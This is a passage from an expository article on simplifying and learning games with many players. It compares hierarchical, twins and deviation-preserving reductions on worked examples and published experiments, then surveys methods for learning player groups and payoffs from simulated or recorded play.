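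In the creator game, two twins on A get 60 users each, and two on B get 40 each, as before. But a player on A whose twin is on B is now the only creator on A and gets all 720 users. A player on B whose twin is on A gets all 480. The indifference condition is

60q + 720(1 − q) = 480q + 40(1 − q),

so q = 680/1100 ≈ 0.618. In the full game, this strategy gives deviation payoffs of about 97.1 on A and 104.4 on B, and it earns 99.9 itself. Its regret is about 4.6, compared with 89.0 for two blocks.

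With a thousand times as many creators and users, the two-block reduction still gives 0.8, and its regret rises to about 100. The twins reduction gives about 0.60002, with a regret of about 0.004.

However, the twins reduction is much worse at predicting payoffs. In its equilibrium, each of the twelve creators expects 312 users, although there are only 1,200 users to share. The other eleven creators always choose the same topic in the reduced game, so a creator often has a topic to itself. In the full game, the eleven choose independently and almost never all pick the same topic. The reduction overestimates the payoff from both topics, but in this game the two errors nearly cancel when a creator compares them. With 12,000 creators, the reduction predicts about 288,000 users each, while the true figure is about 100. To estimate payoffs, an analyst should therefore evaluate the lifted profile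 in the full game instead of using the payoffs from the twins game.

The solution has to give both twins the same strategy, since they represent the same group. Ficici and colleagues point out that such an equilibrium always exists, by the argument Nash used for interchangeable players. The reduced game may also have equilibria in which the twins' strategies differ, which an analyst has to discard.

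Because the reduced game has only two players, it also has at most two strategies in use at once. If there were three topics, no profile in the twins game would have creators on all three, so an equilibrium in which creators randomise over all three would depend on payoffs the analyst had never looked at.

### One player against several aggregates

Deviation-preserving reduction, which Wiedenbeck and Wellman introduced in 2012, keeps the single player of the twins reduction but allows more opponents. Each of the r − 1 other reduced players stands for k = (n − 1)/(r − 1) players of the full game. If d₁ of them choose the first strategy, d₂ the second and so on, then a player that chooses s gets the full game's payoff for

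s against kd₁, kd₂, …, kd_m opponents.

Hierarchical reduction can be written in the same way. Each reduced opponent stands for n/r players, and the remaining n/r − 1 players copy whatever the player does. In deviation-preserving reduction, nobody copies the player. Deviation-preserving reduction with r = 2 is the twins reduction.

When five players stand for 25, each player's four opponents stand for six players each. Suppose again that the five split two, one and two over three strategies. A player on the first strategy has one opponent on the first, one on the second and two on the third, who stand for six, six and twelve players. Adding the player itself gives a full-game profile of seven, six and twelve. The profile is twelve, one and twelve for the player on the second strategy, and twelve, six and seven for a player on the third. One profile of the reduced game thus takes its payoffs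 from three profiles of the full game.

The method requires a moderate number of extra profiles. The analyst needs one for each combination of the player's own strategy and a way of distributing its r − 1 opponents over the m strategies. A four-player reduction of a game with a hundred players and five strategies needs 5 × 35 = 175 profiles, which is more than the 70 for hierarchical reduction but far fewer than the full game's 4.6 million. Wiedenbeck and Wellman also propose a version that needs fewer profiles because it skips near-duplicates. In the 25-player game, for instance, it would simulate either the profile with seven, six and twelve players or the one with six, seven and twelve, but not both.

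Under deviation-preserving reduction, the reduced game has exactly the same symmetric pure equilibria as the full game. Everyone choosing s is an equilibrium of the full game exactly when no player would gain by switching while the other n − 1 stay on s. The reduction copies all the payoffs in that comparison, so the comparison has the same result in the reduced game. The creator game has no symmetric pure equilibrium, and the guarantee does not extend to mixed strategies.

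The aggregates are equal only if r − 1 divides n − 1. With twelve creators, n − 1 is 11, which is prime, so the only exact versions are the two-player game and the full game. In a three-player game, each opponent would have to stand for 5.5 creators. When the two opponents choose different topics, Wiedenbeck and Wellman's rounding rule puts six creators on A and five on B. The following results for the creator game show that putting the leftover creator on B instead changes the answer noticeably.

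| Reduction | Reduced players | Full-game profiles needed | Probability of A | Predicted audience | Regret in full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 1 | 2 | 1 | 60 | 420 |
| Hierarchical | 2 | 3 | 0.800 | 72 | 89.0 |
| Hierarchical | 3 | 4 | 0.678 | 86 | 23.5 |
| Hierarchical | 4 | 5 | 0.639 | 92 | 10.4 |
| Hierarchical | 6 | 7 | 0.612 | 98 | 2.9 |
| Twins | 2 | 4 | 0.618 | 312 | 4.6 |
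| Deviation-preserving, leftover on A | 3 | 6 | 0.570 | 203 | 5.2 |
| Deviation-preserving, leftover on B | 3 | 6 | 0.583 | 204 | 2.9 |
| None | 12 | 13 | 0.6005 | 99.9 | 0 |

The one-player hierarchical reduction is crude because all twelve creators act as a bloc. The twins reduction uses the same four profiles as the three-block reduction but has about a fifth of the regret. Adding a third player does not reliably improve on the twins reduction in this game. Six blocks of two creators do about as well as the better of the two three-player versions, since moving a block of two is not very different from moving one creator.

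### Several groups

All three reductions extend to games with several roles, such as buyers and sellers, by combining players only within a role. Take a market with ten buyers and ten sellers, reduced to two players in each role. In hierarchical reduction, each reduced player stands for five traders. In the twins reduction, when a reduced buyer's payoff is calculated, that buyer stands for one buyer and the other reduced buyer stands for the remaining nine. Each reduced seller still stands for five sellers, so if the two choose different strategies, the buyer faces five sellers playing each one.

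The same reduced player can therefore stand for different numbers of people, depending on whose payoff the analyst is calculating. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) applies deviation-preserving reduction to a financial market with 25 traders and one market maker, a dealer who offers to buy and sell. The reduced game has five traders and one market maker. For a trader's payoff, each of the other four traders stands for six traders in the full market. For the market maker's payoff, each of the five stands for five. With ten trading strategies, the paper counts 7,150 profiles to simulate, whereas 25 traders could choose their strategies in more than 52 million ways.

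The numbers divide evenly only if the number of members in a role is a multiple of the number of reduced players, and the same is true after subtracting one from each. A role with five reduced players meets both conditions if it has 25 or 45 members, but not if it has 30 or 50. With other numbers, the analyst has to round.

Letting players in the same group choose differently adds more profiles to simulate when there are many groups. With four groups and five strategies, using two players per group instead of one raises the number of profiles from 625 to 15^4 = 50,625, because two interchangeable players can choose among five strategies in 15 ways. Ficici and colleagues avoid simulating every profile by estimating the payoffs from a sample of play.

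### Errors without limit

None of these reductions has a general guarantee, and in some games the error can be made arbitrarily large. Suppose there are n creators, with 60n users who want A and 29n who want B. If every creator serves A, each gets 60 users. In a hierarchical reduction with two blocks, each containing half the creators, a block that moved to B would get only 58 users per creator, so everyone serving A is an equilibrium of the reduced game. In the full game, a creator that moved alone would get all 29n users. The regret is therefore 29n − 60, which is 288 with twelve creators and 34,740 with 1,200.

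The twins reduction handles this example correctly, but it fails in others. Suppose the platform in the original creator game gives every creator on B a bonus worth 1,000 users whenever the other eleven creators are split between the topics. The twins reduction uses only payoffs from profiles in which the other eleven all make the same choice, so it omits the bonus and the answer is still 0.618. In the full game, the other eleven are split more than 99 per cent of the time, and the regret is about 620. Doubling the bonus roughly doubles the regret. An analyst can catch this bonus by using more reduced players, but any reduction that leaves out some of the full game's profiles can give a wrong answer because of the payoffs in those profiles.

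A bonus like this is contrived, and in their survey Wellman and colleagues judge deviation-preserving reduction reasonably accurate in a range of natural games. The evidence comes mostly from experiments on games that researchers can solve or check directly.

### Tests on games with known answers

In their 2005 paper, Wellman and colleagues began with an auction whose equilibrium they could calculate. Each bidder has a private value, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and bids some fraction of it. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid. With n bidders, the equilibrium is to bid (n − 1)/n of one's value, or three-quarters with four bidders. In a hierarchical reduction to r players, it is

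n(r − 1) / (r + n(r − 1)),

which is two-thirds when two players stand for four bidders.

The reduced players bid too little because each of them sets one fraction for two bidders. Raising the fraction raises both bids together, so it never helps one of the pair outbid the other, and the gain from bidding more is smaller than it would be for an individual. The error is still much smaller than in a real two-bidder auction, where the equilibrium is to bid half. In the four-bidder auction, bidding two-thirds has just over a tenth of the regret of bidding half. Wellman and colleagues prove that, in this family of auctions, the reduction always gives a better approximation than the smaller auction, and that adding reduced players always improves it. When there are many players, using blocks also distorts the equilibrium less here than in the creator game. With a hundred bidders and two blocks,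 the reduced game's equilibrium fraction is 0.98, and the true one is 0.99.

They also tested randomly generated local-effect games, in which a strategy's payoff depends on how many players choose it or a related strategy. They reduced 15 of these games from six players to three. For the 11 games with only pure equilibria, the reduced game had exactly the same equilibria. In two of the other four, the reduced game had a close match for every equilibrium of the full game, with probabilities within 0.1. In the remaining two, the reduced game had fewer equilibria than the full game, and some of these did not correspond to any in the full game.

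Further tests covered games with four to twelve players and two strategies. Increasing the reduced game from one player to two brought the largest improvement, and each additional player helped less. Wellman and colleagues' benchmark was the profile with the highest total payoff, which ignores individual incentives. Reduced games with at least two players had lower average regret than this benchmark in every case except when four players were reduced to two. The benchmark was hard to beat there because it was itself an equilibrium in 90 per cent of the four-player games.

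Wiedenbeck and Wellman compared all three reductions in 2012 on local-effect games, congestion games and a simulated credit network. In congestion games, players choose among facilities that become less valuable as more players use them. In the credit network, agents decide whom to lend to and risk default. Most of the games had twelve players and six strategies, but one set of congestion games had a hundred players and two strategies. Each test used 250 versions of the game. The credit network versions all came from resampling simulations of a single game, so they are weaker evidence about credit networks in general than 250 separate games would be.

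The researchers solved each reduced game for a symmetric equilibrium and measured its regret in the full game. To compare the reductions fairly, they matched them by the number of profiles each required. For example, with twelve players and six strategies, a three-player deviation-preserving reduction and a four-player hierarchical reduction both require 126 profiles.

In every class of game, deviation-preserving reduction had lower regret than the smallest hierarchical reduction that used at least as many profiles. The differences were statistically significant except in two comparisons of four-player deviation-preserving reduction with six-block hierarchical reduction, one in the twelve-player congestion games and one in the credit network. Three-player deviation-preserving reduction also had lower regret than the twins reduction in every class, although the difference was not significant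 in the credit network.

Hierarchical reduction did especially badly with five, seven or eight blocks, none of which divides twelve. In the local-effect games, it sometimes had higher regret with more blocks. Deviation-preserving reduction performed consistently well even though n − 1 was 11, as in the creator game, and never divided evenly. So the rounding problem in the creator game doesn't seem typical of these games, or at least it was small compared with the errors from moving blocks.

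Wiedenbeck and Wellman also measured the straight-line distance between the probabilities in the reduced game's equilibrium and those in the full game's equilibrium. With two reduced players, the average distance in congestion games was 0.435 for hierarchical reduction and 0.069 for deviation-preserving reduction. With six, the averages were 0.099 and 0.018. In the credit network, the distances were large for both methods. With six reduced players, hierarchical reduction was closer, at 0.467 compared with 0.564. A strategy can have low regret and still be far from the equilibrium it is compared with, for instance because several strategies earn almost the same. The comparison also used only one equilibrium per game.

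The last test was whether analysts can safely use a reduced game to delete dominated strategies. In the credit network, no strategy was dominated in the full game, but many were in the twins game. Moving to four reduced players removed almost all of these errors. In the congestion games, strategies that were dominated in the full game almost never survived in a reduced one. An analyst who deletes strategies using a small reduced game is therefore more likely to delete an undominated strategy than to keep a dominated one.

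These full games were all fairly small because the researchers had to be able to check the answers. A credit network with sixty agents and six strategies would have more than eight million profiles. Wiedenbeck and Wellman assume that a method that does better at reducing twelve players to four will also do better at reducing much larger games.

Deviation-preserving reduction has largely replaced hierarchical reduction but wastes data, according to Wiedenbeck, Yang and Wellman (2018) in *A Regression Approach for Modeling Games with Many Symmetric Players*. A simulation produces payoffs for every strategy in use, but the reduction keeps the payoff for only one of them. They tested 120 random games with 33, 65 or 129 players, sizes they chose to suit the reduction, and found that a statistical model using all the data had lower regret on average. This advantage depends on having enough data.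 Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2015) found in *Learning Payoffs in Large Symmetric Games* that with only 360 simulated samples of a 61-player game, a model of this kind did far worse than the reduction.

### The trading competition

Wellman and colleagues developed hierarchical reduction for a trading competition in which software agents compete to buy flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets, and the method had its first serious use there. They ran more than 37,000 simulated games over ten months to compare the 35 versions of their own agent, Walverine.

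The researchers started with a single block, which only compares how well each version does when all eight agents use it. The winner scored about 250 points more than the next best, but they had designed it to do well against copies of itself. With two blocks of four agents, they simulated 467 of the 630 profiles and found five pure equilibria, none of which included the one-block winner. In more than half of the 467 profiles, one block could gain over 265 points by switching versions.

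With four blocks of two agents, the researchers could cover only 1,775 of the 73,815 profiles, or 2.4 per cent. They ruled out 1,620 of these because a block could gain by switching. Of the remaining 155, they had not compared 154 with any alternative, and only one had survived a comparison. They concluded that about two-thirds of the 35 versions were probably unstable choices, but they could not name a best one. The analysis did give them a short list of situations in which to test any new version.

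These results share a weakness of all hierarchical reductions, which only test whether agents gain by switching strategies in blocks. The researchers ruled out a profile when two or four agents could gain by switching together, even though one agent switching alone might have lost. Likewise, the five equilibria are known to be stable only against blocks of four. The researchers did not simulate any profiles outside the reduced games, so they could not check what a single agent would gain. The scores were also noisy, and after allowing for sampling error, even the most stable mixture they found had an expected regret of 64 points.

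A rival team had already explored the game in a similar way. It tested its agent, Whitebear, in 4,500 profiles, always with an even number of agents on each strategy, which is equivalent to using four blocks of two. Whitebear had the top score in 2002 and 2004. This suggests that a coarse search can be useful in practice, though tournament results also depend on the rest of the agent's design.

More recent studies of financial markets have used deviation-preserving reduction on much larger games. According to the survey by Wellman and colleagues, Erik Brinkman reduced markets with up to 216 agents to games with four or six players in 2018. He then used the full game to estimate the regret caused by the reduction, and found it was small compared with the ordinary variation in the simulated payoffs.

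## How can groups and payoffs be learned from data?

To use a player reduction, the analyst must know which players are alike and be able to obtain any payoff the smaller game needs. Often, though, the analyst has only records of past play, each listing what every player did and earned. Ficici and colleagues' method estimates both the groups and the payoffs from such records, or from a simulator that can produce them.

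### Sorting players by what they earn

The method calculates each player's average payoff from each strategy over all the records. With two strategies, each player has two averages, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then divides the points into K groups, where the analyst chooses K. It starts with K provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. The result can depend on the starting centres, so Ficici and colleagues run the algorithm several times and keep the grouping that allows the most accurate payoff estimates.

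These averages ignore what the other players were doing at the time. Suppose two identical creators have each tried topic A once. One was among six creators there and got 120 users, and the other was among ten and got 72. K-means may well put them in different groups. If players choose at random, as they did in the experiments, such differences even out over many records. They may not even out in a real market, because a seller who opens only in December will look more successful than an identical one who opens all year.

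A player's own payoffs are also a poor guide to its effect on others, although the method assumes that members of a group affect others in similar ways. Two vendors may earn the same at every location even if one plays loud music that drives away its neighbours' customers. Their payoffs give k-means no basis for separating them. Keeping the most accurate of several groupings helps only if one of the runs happens to separate them.

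### From group shares to payoffs

The next step is to estimate an equation for each combination of a group and a strategy. Suppose there are two groups, 1 and 2, and two strategies, L and R. Let a be the share of group 1 that chooses L, and b the share of group 2 that does. The estimated payoff of a group 1 player who chooses L is

β₀ + β_LL·ab + β_LR·a(1 − b) + β_RL·(1 − a)b + β_RR·(1 − a)(1 − b).

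Linear regression finds the coefficients that minimize the squared error over the records. Three similar equations cover group 1 players who choose R and group 2 players who choose L or R.

The equation also applies to a player who chooses L when the rest of its group chooses R, as the twins reduction requires. If a player chooses L, its twin chooses R, and both players in group 2 choose L, then a = 0 and b = 1, and the player's payoff is β₀ + β_RL. With two players per group, this reduced game has four players and 16 profiles.

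Each record supplies many data points, since every player who chose L provides one for an L equation. With 50 players in a group and 15 records of random play, each equation has about 375. But all players in a record face the same shares, so the data contain at most 15 different combinations of a and b. That is enough to fit five coefficients, but the number of coefficients grows quickly with more groups and strategies. Four groups with five strategies need 20 equations with 626 coefficients each.

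Random play also produces a narrow range of shares. When 50 players each choose L or R with equal probability, the share choosing L has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so it is almost always between 30 and 70 per cent. Because the twins game needs payoffs for shares of 0 and 100 per cent, the regression has to extrapolate far beyond its data. This works only if payoffs keep changing at the same rate.

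### A hundred vendors

In the vendor game, payoffs do change at a steady rate. A vendor's payoff is a baseline plus the effects of all the other vendors at the same location, so each extra competitor lowers it by about the same amount. In the main experiment, Ficici and colleagues had a hundred vendors of two types choose between two locations. Vendors of the same type competed on average, and at least one type benefited from the other's presence. The effect between each pair of vendors also deviated randomly from the average for their types.

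The researchers ran ten trials with 15 records each and sorted the vendors into two groups. They compared the twins game with a game that had one player per group, and with two methods that use no model of the game. In one method, each vendor picks the location where it earned most on average in the records. In the other, each group picks the location where its members earned most. If a reduced game had several equilibria, the researchers used the one with the worst result.

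| Method | Mean payoff | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Each group repeats what paid best | −53.98 | 87.75 |
| Each vendor repeats what paid best | −40.20 | 64.44 |
| One player per group | −17.69 | 17.56 |
| Twins | −15.50 | 3.06 |

When vendors repeat whatever earned them the most, the method fails because similar vendors tend to choose the same place. The game with one player per group does much better, but it still moves all the vendors in a group together, so competitors within a group never spread out.

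The twins game had the lowest average regret in every setting tested, with 10 to 200 vendors and 3 to 15 records. With 200 vendors and three records, its regret was 5.48, compared with 33.56 for one player per group and more than 120 for either model-free method. But the averages seem noisy. With 100 vendors and five records, the twins game had a regret of 1.31 in another set of trials, lower than the 3.06 it had with 15 records. The vendor game also suited the method, because its true payoffs were linear and the number of groups matched the number of types.

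### A bar with limited room

The other test used a game that violates the assumption that payoffs change steadily. Ten identical people each decide whether to go to a bar. Going is worth 4 if there is room for everyone who comes and −6 if there is not, and staying at home is worth 0. If the bar holds five, a visitor's payoff drops by 10 when a sixth person arrives and stays the same as more people come.

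Ficici and colleagues put all ten people in one group and estimated the twins game from 45 records, again with ten trials. They compared this estimated game with hierarchical reductions to two and five players, which used the true payoffs. The symmetric solutions had the following regrets.

| Bar capacity | Twins, learned | Two blocks of five | Five blocks of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.482 | 4.000 | 0.351 |
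| 5 | 0.726 | 0.775 | 1.691 |
| 6 | 0.837 | 1.811 | 0.207 |

At capacity 5, using more blocks made the hierarchical reduction less accurate. In the true symmetric equilibrium, each person visits with probability about 0.459. With two blocks of five, one block fills the bar exactly, and the solution is 0.4. With five blocks of two, two blocks leave one place free but a third overfills the bar, so the capacity is effectively 4 and the solution falls to about 0.329. At capacity 4, a block of five never fits, so the two-block solution is for everyone to stay at home, even though anyone who went alone would gain 4.

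Hierarchical reduction also has asymmetric equilibria, in which some blocks go and others stay home. When a whole number of blocks fills the bar exactly, some of these are true equilibria with zero regret. At capacity 5, for example, one block of five goes and the other stays home.

The learned twins game had the lowest regret only at capacity 5, where its lead over two blocks was not statistically significant. But it never failed badly, even though it fits a straight line to a sudden drop. With unlimited records of random play and a capacity of 5, the line would value visiting an empty bar at about 14 and a packed one at about −13, while the true values are 4 and −6. The line is still accurate near the equilibrium, crossing zero at an attendance of 51.3 per cent, because the records are mostly of evenings when about half the people came.

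That share includes the visitor, so if 51.3 per cent of the ten attend, each of the other nine visits with probability about 0.459, almost exactly the equilibrium. The twins game instead applies the 51.3 per cent to the other nine, and the resulting strategy has a regret of about 0.68, close to the reported 0.726. So most of the error at this capacity comes from counting a player among its own rivals, which would matter much less in a group of a hundred.

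### Learning payoffs from counts

Later methods replaced the straight line with more flexible models and stopped using a reduced game. The first were for symmetric games, in which all players belong to one group and only the payoffs are unknown. In 2015, Wiedenbeck and Wellman described each simulated profile by the number of players using each strategy, and used Gaussian-process regression to predict payoffs in all other profiles.

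This technique predicts the payoff in a new profile from the payoffs in simulated ones, relying mainly on profiles with similar counts. If two lists of counts are a distance d apart, their similarity is proportional to exp(−d²/(2l²)), where l is a length scale estimated from the data. A larger l means payoffs change more slowly as players switch strategies. Far from any simulated profile, the prediction approaches a default value, usually zero.

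The 2015 test used 100 randomly generated games with 61 players. Regression and deviation-preserving reduction received the same number of samples, but the reduction needed ten samples of each of a few prescribed profiles, while regression could spread its samples over many more profiles. Regression did badly with only 360 samples, probably because many predictions stayed near the default. With every larger data set, its regret was about 50 units lower than the reduction's. Wiedenbeck and Wellman also found that regression worked better when it predicted how far each strategy's payoff was from the average in the profile. Equilibrium depends on payoff differences between strategies, and predicting distance from the average lets the model ignore changes that affect all strategies equally.

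To find a mixed equilibrium, an analyst also needs to average the predicted payoffs over all the profiles that players' randomising could produce. A faster approximation uses only the average profile. In the creator game, if each of the other eleven creators picks A with probability p, an average of 11p of them choose A, so the approximation estimates the audience on A as 720/(1 + 11p). At p = 0.6 this gives 94.7, while the true expected audience is about 100. For B it gives 88.9 instead of 99.8. Setting the two estimates equal gives p ≈ 0.618, the same answer as the twins reduction, with a regret of 4.6. The error disappears as the number of players grows.

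Wiedenbeck and colleagues removed most of this error in their 2018 paper. They approximated the distribution of the counts with a bell curve. Because the similarity function is also bell-shaped, this gives a formula for the average. In their comparison across 120 games, this version clearly had the most accurate payoffs.

They then added noise to the payoffs in 15 games that had only mixed symmetric equilibria. For deviation-preserving reduction, they tried simulating each profile 1, 2, 20 or 100 times. Repeating the simulations helped up to about 20 times per profile, but by 100 it would have been better to simulate more profiles. Regression had lower payoff error than every version of the reduction, and its equilibria had significantly lower regret.

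An early version of the method estimated payoffs accurately on average but produced surprisingly poor equilibria, because its estimates had large errors in profiles where only one player, or none, used a particular strategy. Such errors matter for any learned game because most equilibria use only a few of the available strategies. To check whether anyone would gain by switching to an unused strategy, the analyst needs the payoff to a player who is the only one using it.

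Random data rarely include profiles in which some strategy has at most one player. If a hundred players each choose among five strategies with equal probability, such a profile occurs about once in 38 million. Wiedenbeck and colleagues solved this by deliberately simulating many more of these edge profiles.

### Learning deviation payoffs directly

A model that predicts deviation payoffs directly does not require averaging over profiles. Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, train a neural network that takes each group's mixed strategy as input and estimates the deviation payoffs.

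The training data come from single plays. In the creator game, the analyst might set p = 0.5, draw a topic for each creator and look up the payoffs. If seven creators draw A, each creator on A gets 102.9 users and each on B gets 96. If five draw A, the audiences are 144 and 68.6. Each play gives a noisy estimate of the deviation payoffs at p = 0.5, but the average audience per creator, taken over all the creators on a topic across many plays, approaches the true value of about 120 for A and 80 for B. The network combines plays at similar values of p, so it doesn't need many at any one value.

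Sokota and colleagues run half of their simulations on mixed strategies from the whole range. They then solve the learned game, simulate more profiles near the equilibria they find, retrain the network on all the data and solve again. They repeat this ten times, so the data become densest where the equilibrium seems to be. Whether a profile is an equilibrium depends on its own deviation payoffs, so errors far from the equilibrium do little harm unless they make other profiles look like equilibria.

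The researchers compared the network with Gaussian-process regression on symmetric games with a hundred players, five strategies and up to 5,000 simulated profiles. Both did well in congestion games. The network had much lower regret than Gaussian-process regression in two harder classes of game, where payoffs rose and fell in waves. Adding noise with a standard deviation one tenth of the natural variation in payoffs made little difference. With five times as much noise, the network did about as well as Gaussian-process regression had done without noise.

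The network was also tested on games with 10,000 players. It performed well with many strategies, but early experiments suggested that it did much worse when there were about as many strategies as players. In that case, few players use each strategy in any one play of the game, so the network has less data to learn from.

Unlike the Gaussian-process formula, the network can handle several groups, but they must be specified in advance. In games with 1,200 players and 12 strategies, regret mostly fell as the researchers divided the players into more roles. They also divided the strategies among the roles, so each player had fewer to choose from. The result therefore does not show that adding groups makes a given problem easier.

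A single network can cover a family of related games. *Game-Family Learning for Simulation-Based Games* (Gatchel, 2025) describes a network that takes the number of players as an extra input. Given the same total amount of data, it predicted payoffs more accurately than separate networks for each number of players. Gatchel also trained such models on an auction with minimum prices up to 8 and tested them with minimum prices up to 15. A model that predicted payoffs for each type of bidder and then averaged them remained accurate beyond the training range, while one that predicted only the average became noticeably worse.

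### Regrouping near the solution

Li and Wellman combined these ideas with clustering, so that the analyst does not need to know the groups. Their first algorithm, K-Roles, begins with an arbitrary strategy profile and repeats five steps. Li and Wellman (2020), in *Structure Learning for Approximate Solution of Many-Player Games*, describe them as follows:

1. Simulate play near the current profile.
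2. Estimate what each player would earn there from each action.
3. Group players with similar estimates.
4. Fit a payoff model for each group, using the stored data.
5. Solve the resulting game, which keeps the full number of players, and use its equilibrium as the next profile.

Players are grouped by the payoffs they get in similar circumstances, which removes much of the problem with simple averages. Judging similarity near the equilibrium also makes sense, because two players may respond alike there even if they would differ in situations that never arise.

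Sampling near a solution makes some actions rare. If a player chooses an action with a probability of 2 per cent, there is about a 13 per cent chance that the player never chooses it in a hundred plays. With 300 players, about 40 would have no data on that action. K-Roles fills each gap with the player's average payoff from all its actions, so these players may look different from others who are really the same.

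Li and Wellman tested K-Roles on random games with 300 players, three actions and three true groups. Each round used 100 new simulations, and the algorithm stored up to 1,000. Over 30 runs, K-Roles usually recovered the true groups quickly. Within a few rounds, it found better solutions than the method of Ficici and colleagues did with either 100 or 1,000 simulations.

The comparison may be unfair to the older method. Li and Wellman describe that method as forming two groups and solving a two-player game, which sounds like the version with one player per group. The twins version would have four players, and its regret in the vendor game was less than a fifth of the other version's. Two groups would also be too few for a game with three groups.

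Using more groups allows a closer fit but leaves fewer players in each group to learn from. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of learning in very large populations, notes that questions remain about how much data is needed for each type of player and how the resources required grow with the number of types.

K-Roles does not suit games like the ring, where it matters who sits next to whom. For these games, Li and Wellman propose a second algorithm, G3L, which learns each player's neighbours, meaning the other players whose actions affect that player. It starts by assuming that each player has no neighbours. It then adds or removes one neighbour at a time, up to a maximum number, always making the change that most improves the payoff predictions.

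Researchers tested G3L on voting games in which people want to support their favourite party but also want to agree with their neighbours. With 100 voters, two parties and 1,000 simulations, G3L identified 91 per cent of the true neighbours. Its solution had a maximum regret of 0.165, compared with 0.315 when voters took turns switching to their best response. With 200 voters, the maximum regrets were 0.075 for G3L and 0.661 for taking turns. With three parties, the researchers had to limit each voter to fewer neighbours to keep the game solvable. G3L then found only 70 per cent of the true neighbours, and its maximum regret rose to 0.298, still better than the 0.513 from taking turns.

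In a third game, 100 players chose how much crime to commit. Their payoffs depended partly on the total amount of crime and partly on what their own contacts did. K-Roles did best when the total mattered most. G3L did best when contacts mattered most, but K-Roles was nearly as good even then, with only two groups. Players with different contacts can evidently have similar enough incentives to share a strategy.

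### Strategies without groups

Grouping gives every member of a group the same strategy, so strategies can change abruptly from one group to the next. An alternative is to learn a rule that assigns each player a strategy based on its characteristics. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks*, use a neural network for this. The network takes characteristics such as a vendor's location or a firm's costs and outputs that player's strategy. It can also take random noise as an input, which allows players to randomise.

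Training such a network is difficult because all players share its parameters. Any adjustment that improves one player's strategy also changes everyone else's, and in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the adjustments for the two players would cancel out exactly. Martin and Sandholm therefore copy the network at every step. They pick a player at random, use the copy for that player's strategy and the original for everyone else's, and calculate the player's payoff. They then work out how changing only the copy would raise this payoff, and update the network accordingly. As in the twins reduction, the calculation varies one player's strategy while keeping the others' fixed.

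The network must also make sharp distinctions between similar players. In one of Martin and Sandholm's games, each firm in a continuum has its own cost per unit and decides how much to produce. Since no firm can affect the price, a firm should produce as much as possible if its cost is below the price and nothing if its cost is above the price. Two firms with almost the same cost may therefore do opposite things. Ordinary neural networks are slow to learn such abrupt changes, so Martin and Sandholm first pass each player's characteristics through 64 sine waves of different frequencies, which make small differences easier to detect.

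With Carmona's two bridges, the boundary between groups depends on how crowded each bridge is. A player-to-strategy network learns this boundary during training, so the analyst does not have to draw it before solving the game.

Martin and Sandholm tested the network on several kinds of game with infinitely many players, including production games, crowding games and games in which players want to conform to their neighbours. Training took less than 15 minutes per experiment, and average regret fell towards zero. They estimated regret from a sample of players, so they could have missed a small set of players with high regret. They have not proved how widely the method converges, and they did not compare it with grouping. They suggest that the method could also help with finite games, but did not test this.

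Other recent work on learned abstraction mostly groups a player's information rather than the players themselves. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) describes a model that learns to represent a poker player's 1,326 possible hands with a much smaller set of typical ones. *Abstraction Agent* has a language model propose three to eight strategic features of a hand, which determine the hand's group. People can read these features before anyone solves the game, and a similar list could describe vendors or creators. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) does group similar players, and it separates the error caused by ignoring their differences from the error caused by treating groups as infinitely large.

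### When the data miss the equilibrium

An analyst with a simulator can collect more data wherever they are needed, but one with only records of past play cannot, and players' usual behaviour may leave large gaps in those records. Suppose the records of the creator game cover only days with seven creators on A and five on B. They show that each creator gets 102.9 users on A and 96 on B, but not what a creator would get by moving from B to A. On the original platform, that creator would get 90 users and regret the move. On another platform, which gives everyone on A a bonus of 20 users whenever eight creators are there, the creator would get 110 and benefit from moving. Both platforms produce the same records, even though the seven-five split is an equilibrium only on the original.

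*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022) gives a general version of this argument for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It constructs two games that fit the same data and proves that no method can do well in both, even though the data cover the equilibrium. The data also need to cover cases where only one player departs from the equilibrium. In the creator game, this means adding days with eight creators on A, to check moves from B, and days with six on A, to check moves from A.

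These extra days are enough to confirm that seven-five is an equilibrium, but not always enough to find it. A model that fills in the missing payoffs badly may create a false equilibrium elsewhere, for example with ten creators on A. *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (2022) proves that a method that learns a model of the game and then solves it may need data on every part of the game. Data on departures from the equilibrium are enough if the game the data represent has only one equilibrium.

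It is also hard to check whether the data cover departures from the equilibrium, because the analyst must already know the equilibrium to do so. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls this problem circular. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that in some games the data may need to cover only the alternative that looks most attractive after allowing for uncertainty, instead of every alternative.

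*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) proves that an equilibrium of an estimated game has a regret in the true game of at most twice the largest payoff error. The factor is two because the model may both overestimate the payoff from the equilibrium strategy and underestimate the payoff from the best alternative. A small average error gives no such guarantee, because a model can be accurate for almost all payoffs and still be wrong about the best alternative.

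Some large errors are harmless, however. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) proves that in a two-player game, errors in the payoffs against strategies that the opponent never uses add nothing to regret. Likewise, the learned bar game could be so wrong about an empty bar and still give a reasonable answer because the bar is almost never empty when ten people each visit about half the time.

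So it makes sense to judge a learned model by its accuracy where single players change their actions. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) uses this principle to choose between models of different complexity when only past records are available. Earlier work usually chose the model that best predicted payoffs in the sampled profiles.

Another response is to prefer equilibria that the data support relatively well. Wellman and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Shao and others that does this by filling in missing payoffs cautiously. This makes an analyst less likely to recommend a strategy because a guess about untried play happened to favour it. But if the only true equilibrium lies in a part of the game that the data don't cover, a cautious method will not find it either.

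## How far from equilibrium can the grouped solution be?

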